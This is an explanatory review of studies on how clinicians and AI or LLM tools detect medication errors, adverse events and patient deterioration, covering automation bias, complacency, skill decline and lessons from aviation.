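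A small LLM found all the errors in Shanghai, while a much larger one found half the errors in Singapore, but the Shanghai task was far easier. A typical prescription there listed two drugs, and most of the errors were visible by comparing the prescription with the drug's package insert. The Shanghai software looked up each drug by its code and gave the LLM the matching insert text. The LLM made false statements about 42 of the 213 prescriptions without that text, and about 10 of them with it.

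Most studies in this area do not test clinicians and AI working together. For example, *Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026) compared five LLMs with one another on 100 prescriptions from a Chinese pharmacists' competition.

### What an override rate can and can't tell a hospital

Most prescription-checking software now in hospitals follows fixed rules, such as warning whenever a doctor orders two particular drugs together. Ong and colleagues cite reports that doctors override as many as 95% of these alerts because of alert fatigue. They also cite a pooled analysis of 68 trials in which such systems improved prescribing by only 4.4%.

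A high override rate does not by itself show that doctors are missing hazards. Suppose software raises 1,000 alerts, of which 60 are real, and doctors accept 50. If they choose well, perhaps 40 of those 50 are real, but if they choose more or less at random, only about 3 are. The override rate is 95% in both cases. Lowering it could do harm if doctors started changing correct prescriptions in response to false alerts.

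A hospital can check a sample of overridden alerts to find out whether clinicians were right to override them. Liu and colleagues checked all 11 alerts that their pharmacists rejected and found that 10 of the rejections were right. Those pharmacists had fewer than 80 alerts to review, most of them correct, and no patients waiting, so a doctor on a busy shift may judge alerts less carefully than they did.

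### Medication reviews on NHS records

Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, ran an LLM over the records of 277 adults in north-west England, selected to include many complicated cases. An experienced clinician graded the results and judged that 206 of the patients needed a change to their medicines. The LLM had flagged all 206 (100% sensitivity), along with 12 of the other 71. But its output was fully right, including the remedy, for only 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%).

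The 100% is the share of patients with a real problem for whom the LLM identified at least one. A patient with a dangerous interaction and a trivial dosing problem therefore counts as found even if the LLM mentions only the dosing problem. Of the 206 patients with a real problem, the LLM got the full set of problems right in 121. In another 28, it named only real problems but missed at least one, and in the remaining 57 it mixed real problems with spurious ones.

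Even the patient-level figure is probably too high, because the clinician judged each patient while looking at the LLM's answer. To estimate the effect, Normand and colleagues ran the LLM ten times on the same records. On a typical rerun, it cleared only 63% of the patients it had first cleared. Based on this inconsistency, they estimated that the LLM could be expected to reach at most about 88% accuracy. Yet the clinician had agreed with its first answers 96% of the time, presumably because they leaned towards whatever it had said.

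The LLM's mistakes in the study suggest what a clinician could add. Only 25 of the 178 failures were factual errors, such as misstating what a heart drug called Monomil XL contains. In most of the rest, the LLM applied a correct rule without accounting for the patient or how care works. It flagged a woman's two strengths of ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, as an accidental duplicate, although no single tablet provides the 3.75 mg she needed. It recommended restarting all the heart medicines that a frail 80-year-old had stopped nine months earlier, whereas the clinician thought her age and frailty called for less treatment. In another case it advised stopping amitriptyline at once, though patients need to come off it gradually.

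A family doctor who knew these patients would probably reject such advice. The doctor could also read the free-text notes, whereas the researchers could give the LLM only coded entries. But Normand and colleagues tested neither clinicians alone nor clinicians with the LLM, so their results don't show whether a busy doctor would correct the LLM's mistakes or accept them. The study's clinician judged that about 92% of the failures would cause at most mild harm if someone followed the advice unchecked. One failure, an instruction to stop a drug that controlled the patient's heart rate, could have caused severe harm.

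The LLM's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.83 for patients on four or fewer medicines to 0.65 for those on 15 or more. Patients on many medicines are also the hardest for a pharmacist to review in a short appointment, so pharmacists and the LLM may well do worst on the same patients.

Better evidence for augmentation comes from routine care. Normand and colleagues describe a trial by Korom and colleagues in 15 primary care clinics in Nairobi, covering 39,849 visits, in which an LLM inside the record system acted as a safety net for clinicians. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients in the two groups reported only modestly different outcomes, and the differences could have been due to chance.

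### Amazon Pharmacy and the trouble with counting near misses

An older system shows how hard it is to interpret a fall in reported errors. When an online pharmacy receives a prescription, a technician retypes the doctor's instructions in standard wording, such as "take one tablet by mouth once daily", and a pharmacist checks the result. A mistake at this step can be fatal, for example if methotrexate capsules that a patient should take once a week are labelled for once a day.

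Pais, Liu and colleagues built MEDIC for Amazon Pharmacy (*Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, 2024). The system suggests wording to the technician and warns when the typed directions differ from the doctor's. During its live test, near misses involving directions fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%).

A near miss here is an error that a pharmacist caught and sent back for correction. Fewer near misses could therefore mean that technicians made fewer errors or that pharmacists caught fewer of them. Suppose technicians used to make 1,000 errors, of which pharmacists caught 900 and 100 reached patients. Near misses would fall by a third, to 600, if technicians now made 667 errors and pharmacists still caught 90% of them, leaving 67 to reach patients. They would also fall to 600 if technicians made 800 errors and pharmacists, reassured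 by the software, caught only 75%, but then 200 errors would reach patients, twice as many as before. Distinguishing these cases requires counting the errors in a sample of prescriptions that pharmacists have approved.

The comparison was also before-and-after, and the earlier suggestion system already used some machine learning. People worked with both systems, so the 33% is the difference between two kinds of software, not between people with software and people alone.

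MEDIC's warnings flagged 95.1% of the past errors they were tested on. Pharmacists had already caught all of those errors, so the figure measures how much the software overlaps with pharmacists, not whether it finds errors they miss. Pais and colleagues acknowledge that the warnings performed differently in live use, which they blame on unpredictable human behaviour, system limits and poor data, but they don't give the live figure.

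Part of MEDIC's advantage came from making no suggestion when it was likely to be wrong. It held back in about a fifth of cases, for instance when the doctor's directions had no frequency or conflicted with a drug database. On the other four fifths, a rival LLM trained on 1.5 million past directions made 42% fewer errors than MEDIC. But the rival always produced an answer, and over all the cases it made 51% more errors. Technicians still worked unaided on the cases where MEDIC made no suggestion, though they at least had no confident wrong suggestion in front of them.

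### Good advice that doctors left out

In Wu and colleagues' NOHARM trial, physicians with AI help did worse than many AI systems alone, and the 2026 version of the study gives some idea of why. Each physician wrote two plans with conventional resources, two with access to the LLM GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Many made little use of the LLM. When they did use it, they sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and those who sent more didn't score better.

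The researchers read the chats from 222 cases and found that the LLM had often proposed an appropriate step that the physician left out of the plan. They calculated that adding all of the LLM's recommendations to the physicians' plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or the LLM's advice alone. Combining the plans this way follows the same rule as acting on an alarm from either party.

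The calculation may overstate how close physicians and GPT-5.4 are to complementarity. It compares the combined plan with what GPT-5.4 wrote in these short exchanges, and the same LLM might have scored higher if asked for a complete plan. It also leaves out the time a physician would need to consider every recommendation, and it doesn't explain the omissions. A physician may leave out a step because it is wrong, seems too obvious to write down, or is unavailable at the clinic.

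Omissions were also the main weakness of the AI systems. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm, and more than 80% of the severe errors were things the system failed to recommend. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. Omissions limit what a human check can achieve, because a physician can strike out a wrong drug in the AI's plan but has to think of a missing blood test independently. Reading the AI's plan first probably makes that harder.

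Wu and colleagues also tested teams of only AI systems. In some, an LLM reviewed its own answer. In others, a second LLM revised the first one's answer, or several LLMs answered separately and another merged the results. Some teams beat the best single LLM, but others didn't, and the gains depended on a strong LLM making the final revision. Review by an LLM from a different developer improved answers by 2.6 percentage points more than self-review, probably because systems from different developers make partly different errors.

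If a second AI system finds much of what the first one overlooked, the clinician who checks the final answer has less to add. The study had no arm in which physicians worked with a team of AI systems, so it did not test this.

### Harm that never reaches the reporting system

Hospitals learn about past harm mainly from incident reports, and staff don't report most of it. The US health department's inspector general compared hospitals' reports with harm found by reviewing the records of patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65. In 2012 the inspector general estimated that reporting systems had captured only 14% of the harm. A 2025 follow-up, on patients who were in hospital in October 2018, concluded that hospitals had failed to capture half of the harm to them. The two studies used different methods and samples, so comparing the figures doesn't reliably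 show whether reporting improved. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* (Trujillo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a research review in which over 95% of the events documented in patients' records were missing from official reports.

Staff often don't report a harm because they regard it as an expected complication or don't recognise it as harm, so researchers look for harms in patient records. Because reading every record in full takes too long, they use trigger tools to shorten the work. A trigger is a clue that something may have gone wrong, such as a dose of naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose. Usually, a nurse searches each record for a fixed list of triggers, and a physician then reads the records that contain one and decides whether harm occurred.

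*Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* (Gutiérrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson, 2025) reviewed 100 studies from 37 countries. The most widely used tool, the Global Trigger Tool, had an average sensitivity of 86.6%, specificity of 68.2% and positive predictive value of 54.5%. Only about ten of the 75 studies that used it reported such figures, and the averages did not give larger studies more weight. An earlier review of eight studies put the positive predictive value at 30.4%.

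Suppose that 100 of 1,000 hospital stays involved harm. At the average sensitivity and specificity, the triggers would flag 87 of those stays and 286 of the 900 without harm. The physician would then read 373 records instead of 1,000, and 23% of them would involve harm. Even a highly skilled physician would miss the other 13 stays with harm, because the physician reads only the records that the triggers flag. The AI's alerts limited detection in the same way in Shanghai.

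Software can take over the nurse's search, and an LLM can also look for descriptions of harm missing from a fixed list. Physicians who read only the flagged records would still miss any harm in the others. The gain would come from reviewing all patients' records instead of the small samples that hospitals review by hand, which may matter more than a few extra percentage points of sensitivity. A hospital that samples 20 records a month learns about very little of the harm to its patients, even if the reviewers miss nothing in those 20.

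### LLMs that read the records

Trujillo and colleagues built SAFE-AI to search ambulance records of children in cardiac arrest for errors in giving adrenaline. The correct dose depends on the child's weight, and an error is severe if the child received at least ten times that dose or waited ten minutes or more for the first one. SAFE-AI uses an LLM only to extract facts such as weight, doses and times, because LLMs read free text well but make mistakes in multi-step reasoning. Clinician-checked code then applies the dosing rules. Two physicians independently reviewed each of the 300 test records to establish the right answers.

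| | Plain LLM | SAFE-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Overdoses: sensitivity | 90% | 79% |
| Overdoses: positive predictive value | 72% | 85% |
| Delays: sensitivity | 98% | 98% |
| Delays: positive predictive value | 66% | 69% |

SAFE-AI raised fewer false alarms than the plain LLM but missed twice as many real overdoses. Most of its misses came from failing to extract a value from a badly formatted or incomplete record. A hospital where staff check whatever the software flags might prefer the plain LLM, because reviewers can discard false alarms but won't see overdoses that the software missed.

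The paper's numbers are inconsistent. The abstract gives accuracies of 97.9% for overdoses and 91.6% for delays, but the results table gives 85% and 94%. The paper's significance test includes no overdose case that the plain LLM got right and SAFE-AI got wrong, which is impossible if the plain LLM really found more of the overdoses. Until Trujillo and colleagues resolve this, the figures are best treated as approximate.

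The physicians disagreed with each other on 28 of the 300 records, about 9%, and settled these by consensus. They took more than ten minutes to review a two-page record that SAFE-AI processed in under one minute. Since their consensus was the reference standard, the study couldn't measure how many errors a single physician would miss, or whether a physician with SAFE-AI would catch more.

Cancer drugs frequently cause side effects, some of them dangerous, and doctors often describe these in their notes without entering a diagnosis code. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* (Zitu, Manne and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies and found that LLMs often detected these events better than diagnosis codes did. In one study of side effects from immune therapy, using an LLM cut the time needed to review about 9,000 patients from roughly nine weeks to ten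 minutes. In another, an LLM had a sensitivity of about 95% and a specificity of about 94%, but only about 15% of its flags were correct.

Those three figures are consistent only if the side effects were rare, present in about 1% of hospital visits. Among 10,000 visits, the LLM would find about 105 of 110 events and raise nearly 600 false alarms. A pharmacist would have to read about 700 notes instead of 10,000. Zitu and colleagues recommend that LLMs flag possible events broadly and pharmacists make the decisions. They also found that most studies only examined detection, and none tested whether the software recommended the right response, such as pausing the drug or lowering the dose.

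Finding a side effect is also different from finding an error. A patient on immune therapy may develop an inflamed bowel even when the treatment was correct. The hazard is that nobody notices in time to treat it, so the speed of the search matters as much as its sensitivity. An LLM would have to read the notes roughly every night to help that patient.

Other software classifies the reports that staff do file. It is trained on reports that people have already sorted, then predicts the type of each new report and sometimes how serious it is. A safety manager can then read a report of a wrong-site operation on the day it arrives, instead of weeks later, after reports of late deliveries and minor falls. Serious events are the hardest to classify because they are the rarest in the training examples. If staff report only 14% of harm, even a perfect classifier would miss the other 86%.

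No study of past harm seems to have given reviewers the same records with and without an LLM's flags, scored the LLM alone, and counted the harmed patients each arm found. Trigger tools come closest, since a person always confirms the flags, but their published sensitivity is for the method as a whole. For prescriptions, the evidence on pharmacists and AI working together comes from eight pharmacists in two trials, neither run while a patient was waiting for the drug.

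## What happens to detection when the AI is wrong or silent?

The software flagged all 62 faulty prescriptions in Shanghai, so the pharmacists there never had to find one it had missed. Most hospital software isn't that thorough, and clinicians can only improve on it by correcting some of its mistakes. To test whether they do, several research teams gave clinicians advice that the researchers knew was wrong. In some studies clinicians stopped most of the bad advice, while in others they did worse than if they had worked alone.

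### Wrong advice and missing advice

**Automation bias** is following an AI's wrong advice. Suppose an early warning system gives a high score to a man whose pulse is fast because he has just walked back from the bathroom. The nurse can see that he is fine, but she calls the rapid response team because of the score. **Automation complacency** is checking patients less often because the AI is monitoring them. Suppose the system raises no alert about a woman who is bleeding slowly after an operation. The nurse used to check such patients every hour, but now she waits for an alert and doesn't check on the woman for three hours.

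Complacency usually harms detection more than automation bias does. A false alert brings someone to the bedside, where they can find evidence against it, whereas no alert prompts anyone to visit a patient the software has overlooked. But automation bias can also hide a hazard when the software is wrongly reassuring. A nurse who is worried about a patient may see a risk of 4% on the screen and trust it over her own evidence.

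Many researchers use "automation bias" for both errors of commission (acting on wrong advice) and errors of omission (failing to act because no advice came). A study with "automation bias" in its title may therefore have tested only one of them.

Both failures reduce the number of hazards that only clinicians find, which limits how much the pair can outperform the AI alone. Clinicians could keep their average skill and still lose that advantage if they did worse on the patients the AI gets wrong.

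### Why a reliable system's errors are hard to catch

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, explain complacency mainly by how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks looks most often at the ones most likely to need them. If software handles one task well, checking it rarely turns up a problem, so the person looks elsewhere. If this explanation is right, people can become complacent without being lazy, and complacency should be worst when they are busy.

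In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, volunteers flew a simple flight simulation, steering and managing fuel by hand while software watched the instruments for malfunctions and sometimes missed one. After about 20 minutes, volunteers whose software had steady reliability caught far fewer of the malfunctions it missed than volunteers whose software alternated between good and poor reliability. Volunteers caught the missed malfunctions very efficiently when watching the instruments was their only task. Hospital ward software is closer to the steady kind, and nurses have other tasks besides monitoring.

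As an AI improves, a nurse who checks the patients it didn't flag finds hazards much less often. In the invented hospital with 1,000 patients and 50 hazards, an AI that finds 70% of hazards and raises false alarms on 10% of the other patients leaves 870 patients unflagged, 15 of whom have a hazard. A nurse who checked unflagged patients at random would find one hazard in every 58 checks on average, or about one every five hours if each check took five minutes. If a new version found 90% of hazards with the same false-alarm rate, only 5 of the 860 unflagged patients would have a hazard, and she would need 172 checks, or more than 14 hours, to find one. Real nurses choose whom to check much better than at random, but the rate at which they find hazards falls too.

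A better system also gives staff fewer chances to see it fail. A nurse who has never known it to miss a hazard has some reason to assume there is none when it gives no alert.

This does not mean that a more reliable system makes a ward less safe. The next table covers hypothetical cases in which staff act on every true alert but find different numbers of the remaining hazards themselves.

| AI finds (of 50) | Left for clinicians | Share of those that clinicians find | Hazards nobody finds |
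|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 15 | 60% | 6 |
| 40 | 10 | 60% | 4 |
| 40 | 10 | 30% | 7 |
| 45 | 5 | 0% | 5 |

If staff halve their own searching after a modest improvement in the software, more hazards go undetected than before, but after a large improvement fewer do, even if staff stop searching altogether. A hospital that upgrades its software is therefore relying on the gain in the software's sensitivity to outweigh any loss of staff vigilance, which few hospitals measure.

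A brief from AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, notes that hospitals often buy AI to reduce mental workload, but that clinicians may have to check its output less carefully to get that benefit. A nurse who checked every patient as thoroughly as before would save no time.

### Nurses and a misleading risk score

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University ran the largest experiment on nurses and a faulty early warning system, with 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. According to the university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), participants acted as staff who monitor patients remotely. Each reviewed 10 real past cases from intensive care and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. A good rater gave high scores to patients who went on to have an emergency and low scores to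 the others.

Every case came with a chart of the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers varied what the AI added to it:

- nothing
- a percentage, shown as a solid red bar, for how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- annotations that highlighted the data most relevant to the patient's condition
- both the percentage and the annotations

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. The university's account gives these figures as "between 50% and 60%" and "over 100%".

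The fall can exceed 100% because the researchers measured the change against how well participants told emergency from non-emergency patients without AI. Suppose that, without AI, the average concern was 7 for emergency patients and 4 for the rest, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement would widen the gap to 4.8 points. A 100% decline would close it, so that participants were equally worried about both groups. A 120% decline would make the gap −0.6, so that they were slightly more worried about the non-emergency patients. A 100% decline doesn't mean that participants made twice as many mistakes.

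Both ranges describe the cases where the AI was most right and most wrong, so they can't show whether the system would help a hospital on average. At the midpoints of the two ranges, an AI that was very misleading in a bit more than a third of cases would cancel out its own benefit. Most working systems are probably misleading less often than that. But the average doesn't account for how serious each error is, and overlooking one emergency can do more harm than several needless visits.

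The cases that went wrong matter most for judging whether clinicians and AI complement each other. The researchers, quoted by Ohio State University, found that neither the nurses nor the algorithm did better in every case, which ought to make them good partners. In the essay, they add that the algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses without AI found easy. When participants saw the algorithm's misleading predictions for those cases, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse. In the terms of the invented hospital, these were hazards that only clinicians find, and the AI's advice led clinicians to miss them.

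### Why the annotations did not help

Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even though the annotations pointed to evidence that sometimes contradicted the percentage. Rayo told the university that the red bar had "swept everything else away". On their own, annotations helped when they pointed the right way and hurt when they didn't, but less than the prediction did.

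One plausible reason is that a percentage is already an answer, while a highlighted heart rate still needs interpreting. Another is that the annotations came from the same software, so they could show a nurse where to look but not that the software had misjudged the patient. In the essay, the researchers reject the idea that participants were careless or deliberately left the decision to the software. They think participants could not reliably tell good predictions from bad, and that the prediction changed how they read the patient's data. Confirming that would require a record of where participants looked.

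The findings are more limited than the sample size suggests because only 12 participants were licensed nurses, so the results are mostly about students. However, the analysis adjusted for clinical experience, and the researchers cite other studies in which years of experience did not reliably predict who would recover from an AI's mistakes. Participants also rated cases on a screen and could not visit a patient or ask a colleague. An experienced nurse who can feel that a patient's skin is cold and clammy might be harder to mislead.

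### An older trial with a biased AI

Wrong AI predictions also misled practising clinicians in an earlier trial, although the effect was smaller. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to judge why patients in written cases could not breathe properly. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Some AI predictions came from an ordinary model, and others from one that the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance to predict pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older.

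Clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. When clinicians also saw a picture of which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the biased model's prediction, their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, which was not a significant improvement. The pictures often showed that the biased model had relied on something irrelevant, such as low bone density, which is common in old age, so clinicians could in principle have caught the error. The trial is nearly three years old, and both AI and clinicians' familiarity with it have changed since.

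### Physicians who stopped dangerous doses

A study in a simulated intensive-care ward in London gave a more reassuring result. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive-care physicians each saw six simulated patients with sepsis, in a room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the bedside nurse. For each patient, they set a dose of fluids and of a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), saw a dose recommendation that they believed came from an AI, and then decided again.

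The researchers wrote the six recommendations themselves. Four were safe and two were unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses. Across 228 trials, physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones from running automatically.

According to the abstract, clinicians rejected 92% of the unsafe recommendations, but that figure includes physicians who asked for a senior opinion instead of stopping the advice. A senior colleague probably would have caught most of these recommendations. But physicians had also asked for senior help in 40% of trials before seeing any advice, so some requests may have reflected a difficult patient rather than suspicion of the AI. Between 6 and 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations got past the physician, depending on whether requests for a senior opinion count as rejections.

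The physicians were also worse at telling safe recommendations from unsafe ones than the 83% suggests. They stopped about 63 unsafe recommendations and 44 safe ones, so the researchers considered roughly four in ten of the stopped recommendations safe. Stopping a safe recommendation isn't necessarily a mistake, because nobody knows the ideal dose for a given patient with sepsis, and a physician might reasonably prefer a different safe dose.

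Several features of the study may explain why these physicians resisted bad advice when the Ohio State participants did not. They were specialists, and they had committed themselves to a dose before seeing the AI's advice. The researchers had also warned them that the AI had done well on past data but that nobody had yet tested it prospectively. The unsafe doses were extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge may have made them easier to stop, and the physicians were under no time pressure. Smaller, more plausible errors during a night shift would be a harder test.

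After one of the two unsafe recommendations, the researcher playing the bedside nurse made three scripted attempts to change the physician's decision. Two physicians, both junior, went from stopping a dangerous dose to accepting it. That is only 5% of the group, but junior doctors on a real ward face many more kinds of pressure than the script included.

### Physicians who did not learn from their own patients

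Staff might also learn over time that their software is unreliable if its mistakes show up in patients' outcomes. Two 2026 experiments tested this. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, recruited physicians online and gave each of them 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as barely sensitive. Physicians chose whether to treat each patient and learned at once whether that patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because both groups responded to the drug in the same way.

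| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| Treated, "high sensitivity" | 89% | 78% |
| Treated, "low sensitivity" | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high" | 70 out of 100 | 68 out of 100 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low" | 51 out of 100 | 47 out of 100 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

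In the first experiment, the drug worked, and the false label led to about five fewer recoveries out of 30 among the average physician's "low sensitivity" patients than in the other group. In the second, the drug did nothing, but physicians still rated it fairly effective, especially for the patients the AI had recommended.

In the first experiment, physicians followed the AI's label and treated about 27 of their 30 "high sensitivity" patients, which left only about 3 untreated patients for comparison. Comparing treated patients across the two labels would still have shown that the AI was wrong, because roughly 70% recovered in each group, about 19 of the 27 labeled "high" and 12 of the 17 labeled "low".

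Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable. The disease was invented, so physicians had no prior knowledge to check the label against, and the instructions did not say whether anyone had validated the system. Doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. These reasons justify the treatment decisions better than the final ratings, which asked only how well the drug had worked.

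The experiments had no group that saw the same labels without the word "AI". In an earlier version, members of the public made the same mistakes with labels that did not come from an AI, so the problem may be that people trust any official-looking category. Physicians' stated attitudes to AI and their views of this system's reliability made no measurable difference to how they treated patients.

Evidence that the software is wrong is much harder to see on a ward, because outcomes become known days later, often on another shift, and nurses have no list of the patients the system failed to flag.

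### What the experiments leave out

The four designs differ in ways that probably explain much of the difference in results.

| Experiment | Participants | What the AI got wrong | When they saw the advice | Effect of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians | Cause of breathing failure | With the case | Accuracy 11 points lower |
| Ohio State | 450 students, 12 nurses | Risk of an emergency | With the patient's data | Ability to tell emergencies apart lost |
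| Festor and colleagues | 38 intensive-care physicians | Drug doses | After setting their own dose | 83% stopped it |
| Vinas and colleagues | 105 and 118 physicians | Who responds to a drug | Before each decision | Most followed it |

All four studies concern wrong advice. Each presented participants with a patient and asked for a judgement, so nobody could overlook a patient because the software gave no alert. The Ohio State cases come closest to silence, since a misleadingly low percentage for a patient in danger is much like a missing alert. But a ward system that alerts only above a threshold would show the nurse nothing for such a patient, and she might never open the chart.

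There is little evidence on what happens when the AI is silent about a hazard. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the accuracy of people reading medical images fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer, but it counts such reading experiments among the smaller or weaker studies. The Singapore pharmacists, who found fewer dosing errors with the LLM than without it, may have searched less carefully for errors it hadn't listed (complacency) or believed its wrong statements about doses (automation bias). The trial was too small to rule out chance, let alone to distinguish between these two explanations.

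Eye movements during colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths (polyps) on the screen, offer a more direct clue. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when the software was on. The attention account predicts this, but the shorter distance could also mean that the doctors searched more efficiently.

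Researchers have a practical reason to study wrong advice rather than silence. If 5% of patients have a hazard and the AI finds 90% of those hazards, it misses one per 200 patients. A participant would have to review about 2,000 patients to encounter ten misses. Researchers can make misses more frequent to shorten the test, but participants soon notice that the software is unreliable and start looking harder, which removes the complacency the test was meant to measure.

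*Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of medicine with aviation by eye doctors and airline safety staff, describes the crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013. The pilots relied on the auto-throttle to control the aircraft's speed and did not realise that they had set it up wrongly. The software gave them no false instruction, but it wasn't holding the speed, and nobody was watching the speed closely enough to notice in time. A hospital has the same problem when an early warning system stops receiving laboratory results and its screen looks the same as usual.

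### Does unaided skill decline?

Paying attention again can end complacency at once, but it can't make up for lost skill. A clinician who has forgotten how to spot a hazard will miss it however hard she looks. Skill matters most when the AI is silent, because the clinician then has to find the hazard alone.

The current argument began with a colonoscopy study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which looked at 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced endoscopists carried out without AI. They found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of the examinations done before their centres began to use AI routinely and in 22.4% of those done afterwards, a fall of about a fifth.

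The study compared two periods and had no group of endoscopists who never used AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the fall. For example, the mix of patients may have changed. In the study by Pedersen and colleagues, endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 56% of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 16% of patients with inflammatory bowel disease. If bowel-disease patients replaced surveillance patients in 15% of a clinic's cases, the detection rate would fall by 6 percentage points with no change in anyone's skill. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences, but not for unrecorded ones such as busier lists or a change in referrals. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the result as a signal from a design open to such confounding and says that it doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

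Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked first without detection software, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp 5 millimetres or larger.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
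| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced group while it was on, and neither group did significantly worse after it was removed. Six of the 13 people declined, five improved and two stayed about the same, which is roughly what chance would produce.

This isn't strong evidence that endoscopists keep their skills after using AI. For the experienced group, the odds ratio for finding a polyp after the AI period compared with before had a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, their detection rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as Budzyń and colleagues reported. The less experienced endoscopists were still learning, and their first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the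 final phase. The Norwegian measure also leaves out polyps under 5 millimetres, which are easy to miss.

The two studies measured different things, and both could be right. Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided work during a period when the same doctors were using AI for other patients. Pedersen and colleagues measured it after the AI had gone, and they suggest that any loss may fade once people return to working alone. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found that unaided detection held steady after the software arrived. The situation that Budzyń and colleagues studied is more relevant to a hospital, because the system usually goes down without warning on a ward where staff relied on it the day before. Even a loss of skill that would fade within a month would still be present then.

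Colonoscopy also differs from watching a ward because the doctor scans a screen for one kind of target, which is largely a visual skill. A nurse who detects deterioration draws on many cues, most of which software doesn't handle, so she may lose less skill from using it. I know of no study that has measured nurses' unaided detection before and after years of using an early warning system.

### What pilots do about it

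Aviation debated this decades earlier. Ong, Merle and colleagues describe an "automation paradox", in which automation weakens pilots' skill and awareness, and the weaker skill creates a need for more automation. One senior pilot used the phrase "children of the magenta line" for pilots who could follow the computer-drawn course on their displays but had little confidence in flying by hand. The industry eventually accepted that automation changes pilots' responsibilities without removing them, and it made practice part of the job.

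Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand on routine flights when the weather is good and the workload is low. Pilots also write down altitude, fuel and time to destination at regular intervals and compare them with the flight plan, so they have to check the instruments even when nothing seems wrong. European rules require 48 hours in a simulator every three years. The same amount of simulator training for a ward of 40 nurses would take 640 hours a year, more than a third of one nurse's working year.

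The comparison with aviation is weaker in other respects. Patients vary more than aircraft of the same model do. Makers of automatic landing systems specify a maximum crosswind for using them, but few early warning systems for patients come with such a limit. A pilot who lets the speed drop can read the true speed on a dial, but a patient's deterioration may not show on any instrument until someone takes a blood pressure. Ong, Merle and colleagues offer aviation as a source of principles, not a blueprint, and cite no trial in which pilots' routines preserved clinicians' skills.

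Trainees may never acquire the skill that their seniors could lose. Natali (2025) calls this "upskilling inhibition". Ong, Merle and colleagues suggest restricting trainees' access to AI until they are competent without it. That has a drawback, because in the Norwegian study the software helped only the less experienced doctors.

### Explanations, training and practice

There is only poor evidence that clinicians are better at spotting bad AI advice when the software explains its reasons, although developers often propose explanations as the remedy for over-reliance. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed doses for written cases. AI advice shifted their prescriptions, but adding a simple list of the factors behind the advice did not shift them further.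 Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were had no relation to whether the explanations changed their prescriptions, so a hospital would learn little about that effect from a satisfaction survey.

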